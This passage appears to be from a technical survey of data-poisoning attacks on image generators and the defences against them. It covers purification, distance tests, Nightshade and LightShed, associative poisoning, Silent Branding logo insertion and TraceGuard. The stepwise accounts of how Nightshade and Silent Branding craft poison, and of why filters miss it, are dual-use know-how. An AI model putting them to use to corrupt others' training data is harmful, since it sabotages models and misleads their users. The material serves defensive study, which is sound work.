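Purification tries to remove the perturbation from every image, so it does not need to identify the poisoned ones. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues tested two versions in *PureGen*, one of which uses a diffusion model. The model adds enough noise to obscure a faint perturbation, then removes the noise. It adds noise for only the first 75 steps of a schedule that normally has 1,000, so most of the image survives.

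The other version uses an energy-based model, a network $G$ trained to give natural images low values. Each step moves the image towards a lower value and adds a little random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \Delta\,\nabla G(x) + \sqrt{2\Delta}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ is the step size. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to its clean original than to the version the attacker supplied.

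Bhat and colleagues purified the training data of image classifiers and measured how often a trigger still fooled them. These are their average results on CIFAR-10 for Narcissus, a backdoor attack that uses correct labels:

| Maximum change per pixel | Share poisoned | No defence | Energy-based | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 10% | 96% | 52% | 6% |
| 16/255 | 1% | 84% | 7% | 5% |
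| 16/255 | 10% | 99% | 78% | 69% |

In the easiest case, purification lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9% to 92.9% with the energy-based version and to 91.0% with diffusion. Saving the images as JPEGs did almost as well, with the trigger working 1.8% of the time and accuracy at 92.9%. JPEG compression was much weaker in some other tests, including one on a different data set where the trigger still worked 19% of the time, compared with 5% after diffusion.

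The hardest case is probably the most relevant to Beerens and colleagues' experiment. They perturbed at least 20% of the images and allowed an average change slightly larger than 16/255. The comparison is rough because the perturbations had different purposes.

An attacker might also poison the data used to train a purifier. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on images poisoned with Narcissus, and the trigger then worked between 1% and 5% of the time in seven of eight tests and 18% in the other. This is surprising because Beerens and colleagues' diffusion model reproduced the perturbations in its training images. The difference may be because a purifier only repairs an existing image, whereas a generator has to draw the whole image from noise. Bhat and colleagues also tested poison designed to defeat the energy-based purifier, and report almost no loss of protection.

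Other groups have tried to make purification faster or less dependent on clean data. *ECLIPSE* (2024) trains a diffusion purifier from a very small set of clean images. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image from a fixed set of learned codes, which leaves little room for a faint perturbation to survive. The paper reports that poison succeeded at most 1.64% of the time and that the method ran 50 times faster than diffusion purifiers.

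Bhat and colleagues protected classifiers, but their method may not protect a generator, which learns to reproduce fine detail as well as to tell classes apart. A generator trained on purified images would also reproduce the purifier's changes, and a purifier can erase small real defects along with the poison.

### Distance from trusted images

A defender with trusted reference data can compare whole sets of images instead of judging them one by one. Beerens and colleagues did this with the Fréchet distance, although they used it to describe their results rather than to raise an alarm. The calculation passes both sets through a network and records its representations. It then compares their averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the numbers spread and vary together:

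$$d^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With only one number per image, the distance is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the numbers for clean images average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and those for generated images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the distance is $4 + 1 = 5$. The class-aware version calculates the distance separately for each digit and averages the results, so that differences between digits don't hide a change within one of them.

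The class-aware distance from clean MNIST rose steadily with the share of poisoned training images. For the fully poisoned model, it was close to the distance for the perturbed training images. However, the distance was computed from the representations of the classifier that the attack had targeted. The perturbations were designed to change that classifier's output, so they would be expected to change its representations too. The distance might be much smaller with a different network. A company would not normally know which classifier an attacker had used, and if it already had a clean set large enough for a reliable comparison, it might not need the suspect images.

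An alarm also needs a threshold, because even a generator trained on clean data will produce images that differ somewhat from the real ones. A permutation test can set this threshold by pooling the generated and real images, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and recording how large a difference arises by chance. Carlini and Wagner tried a detector of this type that used maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference. It failed to detect a set of 100 adversarial images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000.

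Newer versions of the test do better, probably in part because they compare a classifier's representations instead of raw pixels. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that one such test detected 91% of adversarial sets of 100 images but only 59% of sets of 20. Their own method also compares how widely the representations spread and how they respond to added noise. It detected nearly every set of ten images when the perturbations were up to 4/255 per pixel, and they report that it withstood an adaptive attack.

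This method could help check images from a supplier, but an alarm would not show which ones were poisoned. Zhou and colleagues tested sets in which at least 20% of the images were adversarial, and a careful poisoner might alter far fewer. They also note that harmless differences can trigger the alarm. A new camera or a change in factory lighting might set it off.

### From digits to photographs

MNIST is an especially poor dataset for judging detectors. Carlini and Wagner found that one detector worked on MNIST largely because the border pixels of a clean digit are nearly always black, while a typical attack brightens them slightly. On CIFAR-10, the same detector showed no difference between clean and attacked images. Another detector, the most effective of the ten they tested on MNIST, was useless on CIFAR-10. A signature of poisoning found in Beerens and colleagues' digits could fail on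 photographs for the same reason.

It is also uncertain whether the attack itself would work at a larger scale. Many image generators learn from a compressed version of each image, and the compression might discard a faint perturbation. However, larger images give an attacker more pixels to alter.

Adversarial examples exist for realistic images. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used a diffusion model to alter X-rays while preserving their general appearance. The AUROC of a classifier for collapsed lung tissue fell from 0.79 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. But the attack targeted a classifier that was already trained. Repeating Beerens and colleagues' experiment would require training a new generator on the altered X-rays and testing what it produces.

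## Nightshade: filtering altered images out of text-to-image training sets

Nightshade is a free program that alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. A generator trained on enough altered photographs of dogs, for example, draws cats when a user asks for a dog. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago wrote the program for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Nightshade* and test five defences against it, none of which worked well. A detector published in 2025 reportedly catches almost every Nightshade picture. The results differ mainly because the later group trained its detector on pictures that Nightshade had altered.

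### How Nightshade attaches the wrong features to a word

Many image generators, as mentioned earlier, learn from compressed images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the diffusion model learns which features go with which captions. Nightshade chooses its perturbation for the effect on these features, so the perturbation survives the compression. To turn "dog" into "cat", it works as follows:

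1. Collect captioned photographs of dogs, and keep those whose captions are most clearly about dogs.
2. Ask a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. The results, called anchor images, are very typical cats.
3. For each dog photograph, search for a small change that moves its features close to those of an anchor image.
4. Publish the altered photograph with its original caption.

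The search in step 3 minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta) - F(x^a)\|^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the dog photograph, $\delta$ is the change made to it, $x^a$ is the anchor image and $F$ is the encoder. The first term shrinks as the altered photograph's features approach the anchor's. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. The second term penalises any change whose LPIPS value exceeds the limit $p$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

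The altered photograph still looks like a photograph of a dog, and its caption correctly describes one. But the generator receives features typical of a cat together with the word "dog". Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no secret trigger, so anyone who types "dog" gets the wrong image.

### Why a few hundred images can be enough

A training set may contain hundreds of millions of images, but only a small share of them relate to any one word. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the set. Poisoned images aimed at one of these nouns only have to outweigh the clean images related to it.

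Each poisoned image also has more influence than a clean one. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and caption, so the changes they make to the generator's parameters partly cancel out, whereas the changes from Nightshade's images reinforce one another because they all push the generator towards the same typical cat.

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 objects and art styles in four generators. They asked each poisoned generator for 1,000 images of the target and used a separate classifier to count how many showed something else. The share was below 8% for unpoisoned generators, 70% to 80% with 50 Nightshade images in the training data, and above 84% with 200. Crude poison, made by putting dog captions on ordinary pictures of cats, needed 500 to 1,000 images for a similar effect.

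These numbers depend heavily on how much clean data is used alongside the poison. The three large generators in the tests had already finished their main training, and the group only updated them with 100,000 new images. The word "dog" appears with about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's images, so an update of that size might contain only about 100 clean examples of dogs. Still, the generators' earlier training had included an average of 986,000 images related to each target, and the poison overrode what they had learned from those images.

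The fourth generator was trained from scratch on a million images, and the attack on it needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the target. If the same proportion held for the 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic, an attack on "dragon", which has about 624,000 related images, would need roughly 12,500 poisoned ones. A few hundred images are therefore a realistic threat to a small data set or an update, but probably not to a common word in a very large model trained from scratch.

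The damage also spreads to related words. These are the results for one of the large generators, Stable Diffusion XL, after 100 poisoned images aimed at a single concept:

| Distance from the targeted concept | Concepts at that distance, on average | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

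The distance measures how far apart two concepts are in the text encoder's representations. A company therefore cannot repair the model by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests.

Poisoning many concepts can damage the whole model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the generator's FID, the measure of distance from real images introduced earlier, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise. But this took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far higher share than a few artists could place in a web-scale collection.

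### The five defences that Shan and colleagues tested

For most of these tests, the group made 300 poisoned images for each targeted concept. They set each of the three filters that score individual samples to wrongly flag 10% of the clean data. At that rate, a filter that flagged images at random would also catch 10% of the poisoned images.

| Defence | Poison caught | Precision | Reduction in attack success |
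|---|---|---|---|
| Remove samples with high loss | 47% | 73% | under 5% |
| Remove images that fit their captions badly | 47% | 63% | under 4% |
| Remove samples with unusual gradients | under 32% | – | – |
| Replace every caption | – | – | under 6% |

The high-loss filter uses a clean, already trained generator to calculate the loss on each new sample. A generator trained on clean images of dogs should make large errors on cat features captioned "dog". But many clean web images have odd contents or bad captions, and their losses are high too. The filter caught 141 of the 300 poisoned images, and the other 159 were more than enough to keep the attack working.

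The second filter uses an alignment model, a network that scores how well a caption describes an image. Companies that collect web images already use such models to discard bad captions. The filter detected the crude poison, in which pictures of cats are captioned as dogs, with 91% precision and 89% recall. Its recall fell to 47% against Nightshade, because the altered photographs still show what their captions describe. Shan and colleagues suggest that the alignment model captures broad content, while a generator's encoder preserves the fine detail that Nightshade alters. They thought a customised alignment model might do better, but left this for later work.

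The gradient test used a standard outlier detector to look for samples with unusual gradients in a data set where 1% of the samples were poisoned. Like the representation filters described earlier, this method depends on the clean data being uniform enough for poisoned samples to stand out.

Automatic recaptioning replaces the original captions with new ones written by another model. This would correct the caption on an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "dog". For a Nightshade image captioned "dog", it usually produces another caption about a dog, which leaves the harmful pairing in place.

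The fifth defence counts how often each concept appears and raises an alarm when the count jumps. Shan and colleagues compared pairs of random, unpoisoned samples of 500,000 images, all drawn from the same large collection. The frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%, so an alarm set at that level would miss over 91% of the attacks and falsely flag almost a fifth of all concepts. Real collections would vary even more, because news and fashion change what people post.

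Running several filters together would help, but perhaps not enough. If the errors of the loss and alignment filters were independent, about 84 of the 300 poisoned images would pass both, which is more than the 50 that gave a success rate of 70% to 80%. Using both filters would also discard about 19% of the clean data.

### The loss filter on a realistic data set

A precision of 73% sounds as if most of the images removed would be poisoned. In a large collection, almost none of them would be. Suppose a set of 500,000 images contains 300 poisoned ones, and the loss filter performs exactly as it did in the test:

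| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 141 | 49,970 |
| Kept | 159 | 449,730 |

The precision is now 141 out of 50,111, or about 0.3%. The filter discards about 354 clean images for each poisoned one it catches.

The published precision is so much higher because the test data must have been far richer in poison. The share can be worked out from the other figures:

$$\frac{\text{poisoned}}{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} \times \frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}}$$

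For the loss filter this gives $(0.73/0.27) \times (0.10/0.47) \approx 0.58$, so about 37% of the test set was poison. The same calculation gives about 27% for the alignment test on Nightshade and 53% for the test on crude mislabelled poison. Even that last filter, with 89% recall, would have a precision of only about 0.5% on the 500,000 images.

A company with more images than it needs might still use a filter with low precision and accept losing a tenth of its images. Shan and colleagues object that the clean images with the highest losses are often unusual cases that help a model handle rare subjects. The filter's more serious failure is that it leaves 159 poisoned images in the training set.

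An attacker can also compensate for a weak filter by publishing more poisoned images. A filter with 47% recall would miss 318 of 600. Making the extra 300 would take about eight hours on one graphics card, at the reported 94 seconds per image.

### LightShed

Shan and colleagues assumed that the defender had access to Nightshade's method, but none of their five defences used a detector trained on its output. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained one in *LightShed*. Anyone can download Nightshade, so a defender can run it on ordinary pictures to get as many altered examples as needed.

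Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the resulting detector as an autoencoder trained to rebuild only the perturbation rather than the whole picture. Its output should be almost blank if the picture is clean, and should contain the pattern that the tool added if the picture has been altered.

LightShed then calculates the Shannon entropy of this output, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

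$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with value $k$. A blank output has zero entropy. LightShed flags the picture if the entropy is above about 0.07. This threshold is very low, since an output with only two values would roughly reach it if about one pixel in a hundred differed from the rest. To clean a flagged picture, LightShed subtracts the rebuilt perturbation from it.

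Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. At that rate, it would probably catch all 300 poisoned images in the earlier example of 500,000. An attacker would have to publish about 500,000 poisoned images to get 100 past such a filter, and making them would take one graphics card nearly a year and a half.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean test images could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.03% in use. At that rate, it would discard about 150 clean images from the set of 500,000, and its precision would be about 67%, still much higher than 0.3%.

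Martin and colleagues provide some independent evidence, with an important limitation. They ran the finished LightShed model, without retraining it, on noise patterns laid over a single picture. Each pattern appeared through six different masks at eight strengths, giving 48 versions:

| Noise laid over the picture | Versions flagged |
|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| Nightshade | 93.8% |
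| Random noise | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

Glaze, from the same Chicago group, protects an artist's style against people who fine-tune a generator on a few of the artist's pictures. The Nightshade and Glaze rates each correspond to a whole number out of 48, so they probably describe the masked patterns, some of which were very faint. Martin and colleagues discuss them as if they came from ordinary pictures treated with the tools. LightShed may well do better than 50% on ordinary Glazed pictures.

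LightShed flagged the finest random noise in most versions, even though that noise carries no poison, so it might also flag grainy photographs. It never flagged the coarsest noise. Martin and colleagues attribute this to LightShed's training, which had prepared it for patterns like those of Glaze and Nightshade.

### Known tools and unknown ones

The five earlier defences checked for general anomalies, such as an unusual loss or gradient, or a poor caption. Nightshade images don't especially stand out on these measures because the web contains many stranger images. LightShed instead detects the specific pattern that a particular kind of tool leaves behind. This pattern is faint but regular enough for a network to learn from examples.

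Martin and colleagues compared how LightShed's network internally represented nine pictures and their altered versions. Each altered picture lay close to its clean original, and the traces of the tool appeared only as smaller differences within each group. A filter that looked for outliers in the whole collection would therefore mostly find unusual subjects, but a detector trained on examples can learn to ignore the subject.

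LightShed assumes that the poison resembles the output of tools its developers could obtain, which fits the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that every filter needs an assumption about clean data or attacks. For artists' tools the assumption is often sound, because a tool that thousands of artists can download is also available to AI companies. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, likewise describes LightShed's first step as detecting "known poisoning techniques".

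If an attacker writes a private tool, the defender has no examples of its output to learn from. Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed model can recognise pictures altered by different techniques, which may help against a new tool closely related to the old ones. Martin and colleagues' test with coarse noise suggests that this ability has limits, but the evidence is only partial, because noise that evades the detector may not poison a generator.

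A toolmaker can also change a public tool after somebody publishes a detector. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* announces that version 2.1 includes changes to resist a new attack. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a model to remove that version's perturbations from pictures, and reports promising results. Developers on both sides can keep responding to each other, but an artist can't update copies of a picture that companies have already collected. A company can keep those copies and wait for a better detector before it trains.

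Some removal methods don't depend on knowing which tool altered the image. One adds noise to a picture, then runs a program that sharpens and enlarges noisy images. Martin and colleagues note that this works better on flat, smooth artwork than on heavily textured pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models now pose a similar threat to protective perturbations in general. A company could run such a model over every image without first deciding which ones were poisoned, but as with the purifiers in the previous section, it would then be training on pictures the model had altered.

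A company can also test the generator after training. Nightshade needs no trigger, so an ordinary prompt can reveal the poisoning, as when a request for a dog produces a cat. Testing a list of important words this way is practical, but testing every word is harder because LAION-Aesthetic's captions contain 22,833 different valid English words. Shan and colleagues say the main remedy for a poisoned model is to return to an older version. Further training on clean data did little in their test, where a generator poisoned with 500 images still produced the wrong picture 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

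### The case for poisoning and the case for filtering

Artists turned to these tools because the alternatives depend on the goodwill of AI companies. A website can use a published file to ask crawlers to stay away, and an artist can join an opt-out list, but a company may ignore both. Shan and colleagues add that nobody outside the company can reliably check whether it has complied. They argue that the risk of poisoning gives companies a reason to respect such requests or pay for a licence.

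Some artists wanted a more active form of protection from the start. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, the artist Karla Ortiz told the Chicago researchers that she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* reports that the illustrator Paloma McClain found that several models had trained on her art without credit or payment. She expected Nightshade to have a noticeable effect if enough artists used it. Artists downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days, but that figure does not show how many altered pictures ended up in training data.

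Companies that train models have reasons to filter even if they accept the artists' complaint. A filter cannot distinguish images altered in protest from those altered for sabotage, and Nightshade works on any word, not only the names of artists and styles. Customers who had no part in collecting the data may receive wrong pictures. Altered images can also reach a company that pays for its data, if a supplier obtained them from the web. SoylentNews notes that the EU's AI Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, and that people who deliberately poison a model might break computer-misuse laws in the US or UK.

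Filtering can serve both artists, who want their pictures kept out of the model, and companies, which want to avoid poisoned data. Shan and colleagues argue that if companies learn to detect and discard pictures altered with Nightshade, the alteration works as a request not to train on them that companies have a reason to obey.

LightShed's removal step disrupts this arrangement by making the pictures usable for training again. LightShed's developers say they published it to warn artists and encourage stronger tools, and its website offers the code only on request and for research. A company that only wants to keep poisoned images out of its data needs the detector but not the removal step.

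## Poisoning that leaves every single sample looking normal

LightShed works because Nightshade leaves a trace in every picture it alters. An attacker who uses only genuine, correctly labelled photographs leaves no such trace, but can still change what a generator learns by choosing which photographs go into the training set. A sample-level filter checks one sample at a time, so it cannot detect this attack. A defender can find any sign of it only by counting features across the whole data set or comparing samples with one another.

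### Associative poisoning

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. Their main example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and two of its labels, "high cheekbones" and "male". The attacker makes two kinds of replacement, in equal numbers:

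- photographs of men without high cheekbones give way to photographs of women without them;
- photographs of women with high cheekbones give way to photographs of men with them.

The first replacement removes men and the second adds the same number back. Neither changes how many people have high cheekbones. These are the shares when the attacker makes as many replacements as possible:

| Photographs | Before | After |
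|---|---|---|
| Men with high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |
| Men without | 29% | 0% |
| Women with high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
| Women without | 26% | 55% |
| All men | 42% | 42% |
| Everyone with high cheekbones | 45% | 45% |

A filter that checks how common each feature is would find nothing wrong, yet every man in the data now has high cheekbones and almost no woman does. The correlation between two yes-or-no features measures the change:

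$$r = \frac{P_{11}P_{00} - P_{10}P_{01}}{\sqrt{P_{1\cdot}\,P_{0\cdot}\,P_{\cdot 1}\,P_{\cdot 0}}}$$

$P_{11}$ is the share of photographs with both features, $P_{00}$ the share with neither, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares with only one. The denominator contains only the overall shares with and without each feature (0.45, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.58), so the attack leaves it at about 0.246. The numerator rises from $0.13 \times 0.26 - 0.32 \times 0.29 = -0.059$ to $0.42 \times 0.55 - 0.03 \times 0 = 0.231$. The correlation therefore rises from about −0.24 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two features always occur together.

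Smaller attacks have proportionally smaller effects. If the attacker makes each kind of replacement in a share $x$ of the data, the numerator rises by exactly $x$. Replacing 1% of the photographs ($x = 0.005$) raises the correlation by about 0.02, and replacing 12% erases the original correlation.

The same idea applies to measurements such as the pump readings in the first section. Suppose one record pairs 60°C with a pressure of 3 bar, and another pairs 80°C with 5 bar. If the attacker swaps the two pressures, the average and spread of each quantity stay the same. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, changes by

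$$\frac{1}{n}(x_i - x_j)(y_j - y_i) = \frac{(60-80)(5-3)}{n} = -\frac{40}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. Enough swaps of this kind turn a positive relation into a negative one.

### What the generators learned

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a GAN and a diffusion model, using small versions of the CelebA photographs and, for the GAN only, photographs of food from a recipe collection. For each setting, they trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, because two training runs on the same data can give quite different generators. Classifiers then labelled the features in the generated images. These are the average correlations:

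| Features | Generator | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| Vanilla, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |

All six changes are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. The correlations are much weaker in the generated images than in the training data, perhaps partly because the generators reproduce such relations only roughly. Classifier errors would also weaken the measured correlations, in which case the real effect is larger than the table shows.

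The evidence is weaker for continuous quantities, such as sensor readings. The group tried to change the correlations between the average red, green and blue levels of the face photographs. With the GAN, only one of six attacks had a significant effect. With the diffusion model, two attacks meant to lower a correlation did so, but an attack meant to raise a correlation lowered it instead.

### How hidden the attack was

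The attack on cheekbones replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training photographs (58%), which few attackers could do. Mohus and colleagues took the replacements from photographs they had held back from training, and acknowledge that these could supply at most 20% of the full data set without repeats. That implies about 40,500 held-back photographs, of which roughly 5,300 would show men with high cheekbones. The attack needed 35,085 such photographs, so each would have had to appear about seven times. An ordinary search for duplicate images would reveal the repeats, unless the attacker had a larger supply of photographs or edited existing ones.

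The group also tested smaller attacks on the GAN, using the open-mouth and lipstick features. The correlation rose significantly when the attacker controlled 10% of the data. At 5% the rise was not significant, but comparing ten models with ten others could easily miss a small effect. Some backdoors need far less poison than 10% of a large data set.

In the tests by Mohus and colleagues, the FID differed significantly between clean and poisoned models in three of the six settings, all with the GAN. It was worse after poisoning for both pairs of facial features, and better for vanilla and baking soda. These results only partly support their claim that the poisoned models produced images of comparable quality. They argue that a real victim would have no clean model to compare with, which is fair, but a company that retrains the same generator every few months might have one.

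They also found no significant change in how often each feature appeared in the generated images, but the models varied too much for this to be strong evidence. In one setting, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the twenty models, so only a large shift would have been detectable.

### What a detector would have to count

To compare how well attacks hide, Mohus and colleagues define levels of simple detector. Each one knows some statistics of the clean data and checks whether the new data match. Here $N$ is the number of samples and $M$ the number of features:

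| Level | What the detector checks | Computing time | Statistics to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of samples | proportional to $N$ | 1 |
| 1 | How often each feature occurs | proportional to $NM$ | proportional to $M$ |
| 2 | How often each pair occurs together | proportional to $NM^2$ | proportional to $M^2$ |

Associative poisoning passes the first two levels and fails the third. The group considers a level 2 detector infeasible in practice, partly because of the computation it requires, but their own formulas do not support this for a modest number of features. CelebA labels 40 features, which make 780 pairs. Counting every pair in 121,599 photographs takes about 95 million look-ups, which an ordinary laptop could do in seconds. Even the 9,880 possible triples would be manageable.

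Checking triples of features matters because an attack can leave the statistics for every pair unchanged. Suppose a data set records three switches, each on half the time and independent of the others. An attacker keeps only the records in which an even number of switches are on. Each switch is still on half the time and each pair still looks independent, but the state of any two switches now determines the third. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable only if the defender checks groups of every size, since 40 features form about a trillion groups.

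More seriously, the attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled. CelebA has no label for the colour of the wall behind a person, for example, so counting labels would not reveal that somebody had linked wall colour to age.

False alarms also increase with the number of comparisons. A test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged pairs would flag about 39 of the 780, so the defender needs a stricter threshold, which requires more reference data.

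### The proposed defence

Mohus and colleagues expect existing filters to fail against associative poisoning, but they did not test any. Spectral signatures, for instance, detect a group of samples that stands apart, whereas associative poisoning spreads its effect over many ordinary samples. This reasoning is plausible, especially when every replacement is a genuine photograph.

They propose a two-step defence, which they also did not test. The defender first measures the association between every pair of labelled features and flags the pairs with the most extreme associations. The defender then makes the features in each flagged pair independent by resampling the data, changing labels or running the attack in reverse.

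The first step would probably catch the full attack on cheekbones, because few natural pairs have a correlation of 0.94. It could easily miss a smaller attack, which would look like an ordinary association, such as the one between wearing lipstick and being a woman in photographs. An attacker might also want to erase a real relation, which moves the pair's correlation towards zero, where most harmless pairs already are. Replacing 12% of the CelebA photographs would do this to cheekbones and sex, and a search for extreme values would then miss the pair.

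The second step could also introduce errors. The clean correlation in CelebA was −0.24, so forcing it to zero would still leave an error, though a smaller one than the attacker's. A pump's temperature and pressure are physically linked, so removing their correlation would teach the generator something false. Mohus and colleagues recognise that natural associations can be stronger than planted ones, and that removing samples to break several associations could shrink the data set considerably.

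Trusted reference data would help with both steps by showing what each correlation ought to be. The group calls guaranteed-clean data sets unrealistic but suggests using a small one to strengthen the defence. The reference set might not have to be large. With 2,500 labelled samples, a correlation near zero typically varies by about 0.02 by chance, so a shift of 0.1 would stand out even among 780 pairs. Rare features would need many more samples. The reference data would also have to come from the same kind of source as the data being checked, because a natural difference between two populations would look like an attack.

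A company without trusted data could compare its suppliers. If an attacker controls a tenth of the photographs and the company knows which tenth, the correlation might be near 0.94 in that tenth and about −0.24 in the rest. This would not work if the attacker spread the replacements over many accounts or if the company had only one supplier.

### Silent Branding

An attack can also alter individual images while keeping each one harmless-looking. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) inserted company logos into pictures so that an image generator trained on them would add the logos to its output unprompted. A user who asks for a backpack on a sunny hill gets a backpack with the logo on it. The attack needs no trigger and leaves the captions of the poisoned pictures unchanged.

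The program that inserts the logos works as follows:

1. Fine-tune an image generator on a few pictures of the logo until it can draw it.
2. Add a little noise to the picture being poisoned and let the generator redraw it with a prompt asking for the logo. Repeat this until a logo appears somewhere.
3. Return to the original picture and redraw only that area, matching the picture's style.
4. Enlarge the area and sharpen the details of the logo.

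The second step finds a place where a logo looks natural, such as a shirt or the back of a chair. The program skips pictures without a suitable place, such as a photo of an empty snowfield.

Jang and colleagues asked people to review 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures for use in training, and warned them that some might be manipulated. The reviewers flagged few of the poisoned pictures, although they easily spotted logos that a simpler program had pasted in at random. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can examine images, flagged the poisoned pictures only about as often as it wrongly flagged the originals. Scores for how well a picture fits its caption also barely changed. The poisoned pictures looked ordinary because many real photographs contain a logo.

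The group then fine-tuned a generator on the poisoned pictures and gave it prompts that did not mention logos. These are the averages for eight invented logos, on a set of 3,000 varied pictures and a set of 78 tarot cards:

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, varied set | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
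| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An attacker needs much less poison to target one subject or phrase. When the group put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the pictures made it appear in 48.5% of the images generated from backpack prompts. A second generator trained on the first one's output also produced the logo.

The attack depends on repetition, so Jang and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o several pictures together. Once the model had detected the logo in one picture, it also found the logo in others. Joining four pictures into one image also helped, but some poisoned pictures still went undetected. They present these results as examples and give no detection rate. They also found the method too expensive for a large data set and left a cheaper version for later work.

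This check takes a lot of computation partly because it has to compare many pictures. If a quarter of the pictures contain the logo, a random group of four includes at least two of them about 26% of the time. If only 1% do, the group would need about 100 pictures for the same chance. A defender could reduce that number by grouping pictures with similar captions, which would bring the poisoned backpacks together. Grouping would help less against a logo scattered over unrelated subjects.

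### TraceGuard

A person or a model comparing pictures has to notice what they have in common. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, automate the comparison for collections of images paired with text. They start from what poison must do to succeed. A small number of poisoned samples can change a model only if their gradients reinforce one another. If $n$ samples have gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the squared length of their average is

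$$\|\bar{g}\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

This is large only if many pairs of gradients point in similar directions. An attacker can make each sample look normal, but making the samples' gradients point in unrelated directions would weaken the attack.

TraceGuard does not calculate these gradients, because that would require training the model first. It uses existing image and text encoders to look for indirect signs that samples are working together. For each sample, it finds the ten most similar images and the ten most similar texts in the collection, then makes six measurements:

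- **Neighbour support, in two directions.** If two images are alike, are their texts alike? If two texts are alike, are their images?
- **Neighbour disagreement.** Does moving from a sample to similar images and then to similar texts lead to the same samples as moving in the opposite order?
- **Support gap.** How much less alike are the neighbours in one medium than in the other?
- **Phrase frequency.** How common in the collection is the sample's most repeated phrase?
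- **Erasure gain.** Does deleting one phrase make the text fit better with the texts of similar images?

A caption that appears on many unrelated pictures, for example, has similar texts around it but dissimilar images. No single measurement exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines six measurements into five rankings of the whole collection. It counts how many of the rankings place each sample in the top 10%, and starts from the ranking whose top samples also rank highest in the other four.

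TraceGuard then chooses how many samples to remove, without knowing how many are poisoned. For each of several shares $p$, it calculates a contrast $c$, the average count among the top samples minus the average among the rest. It chooses the share with the highest $p(c - 2)$, provided that $c$ is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of samples have an average count of 4 and the rest about 0.3. The contrast is 3.7, which gives $0.05 \times 1.7 = 0.085$. If the top 20% have an average count of 2.3 and the rest 0.05, the value is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, so TraceGuard chooses the smaller group.

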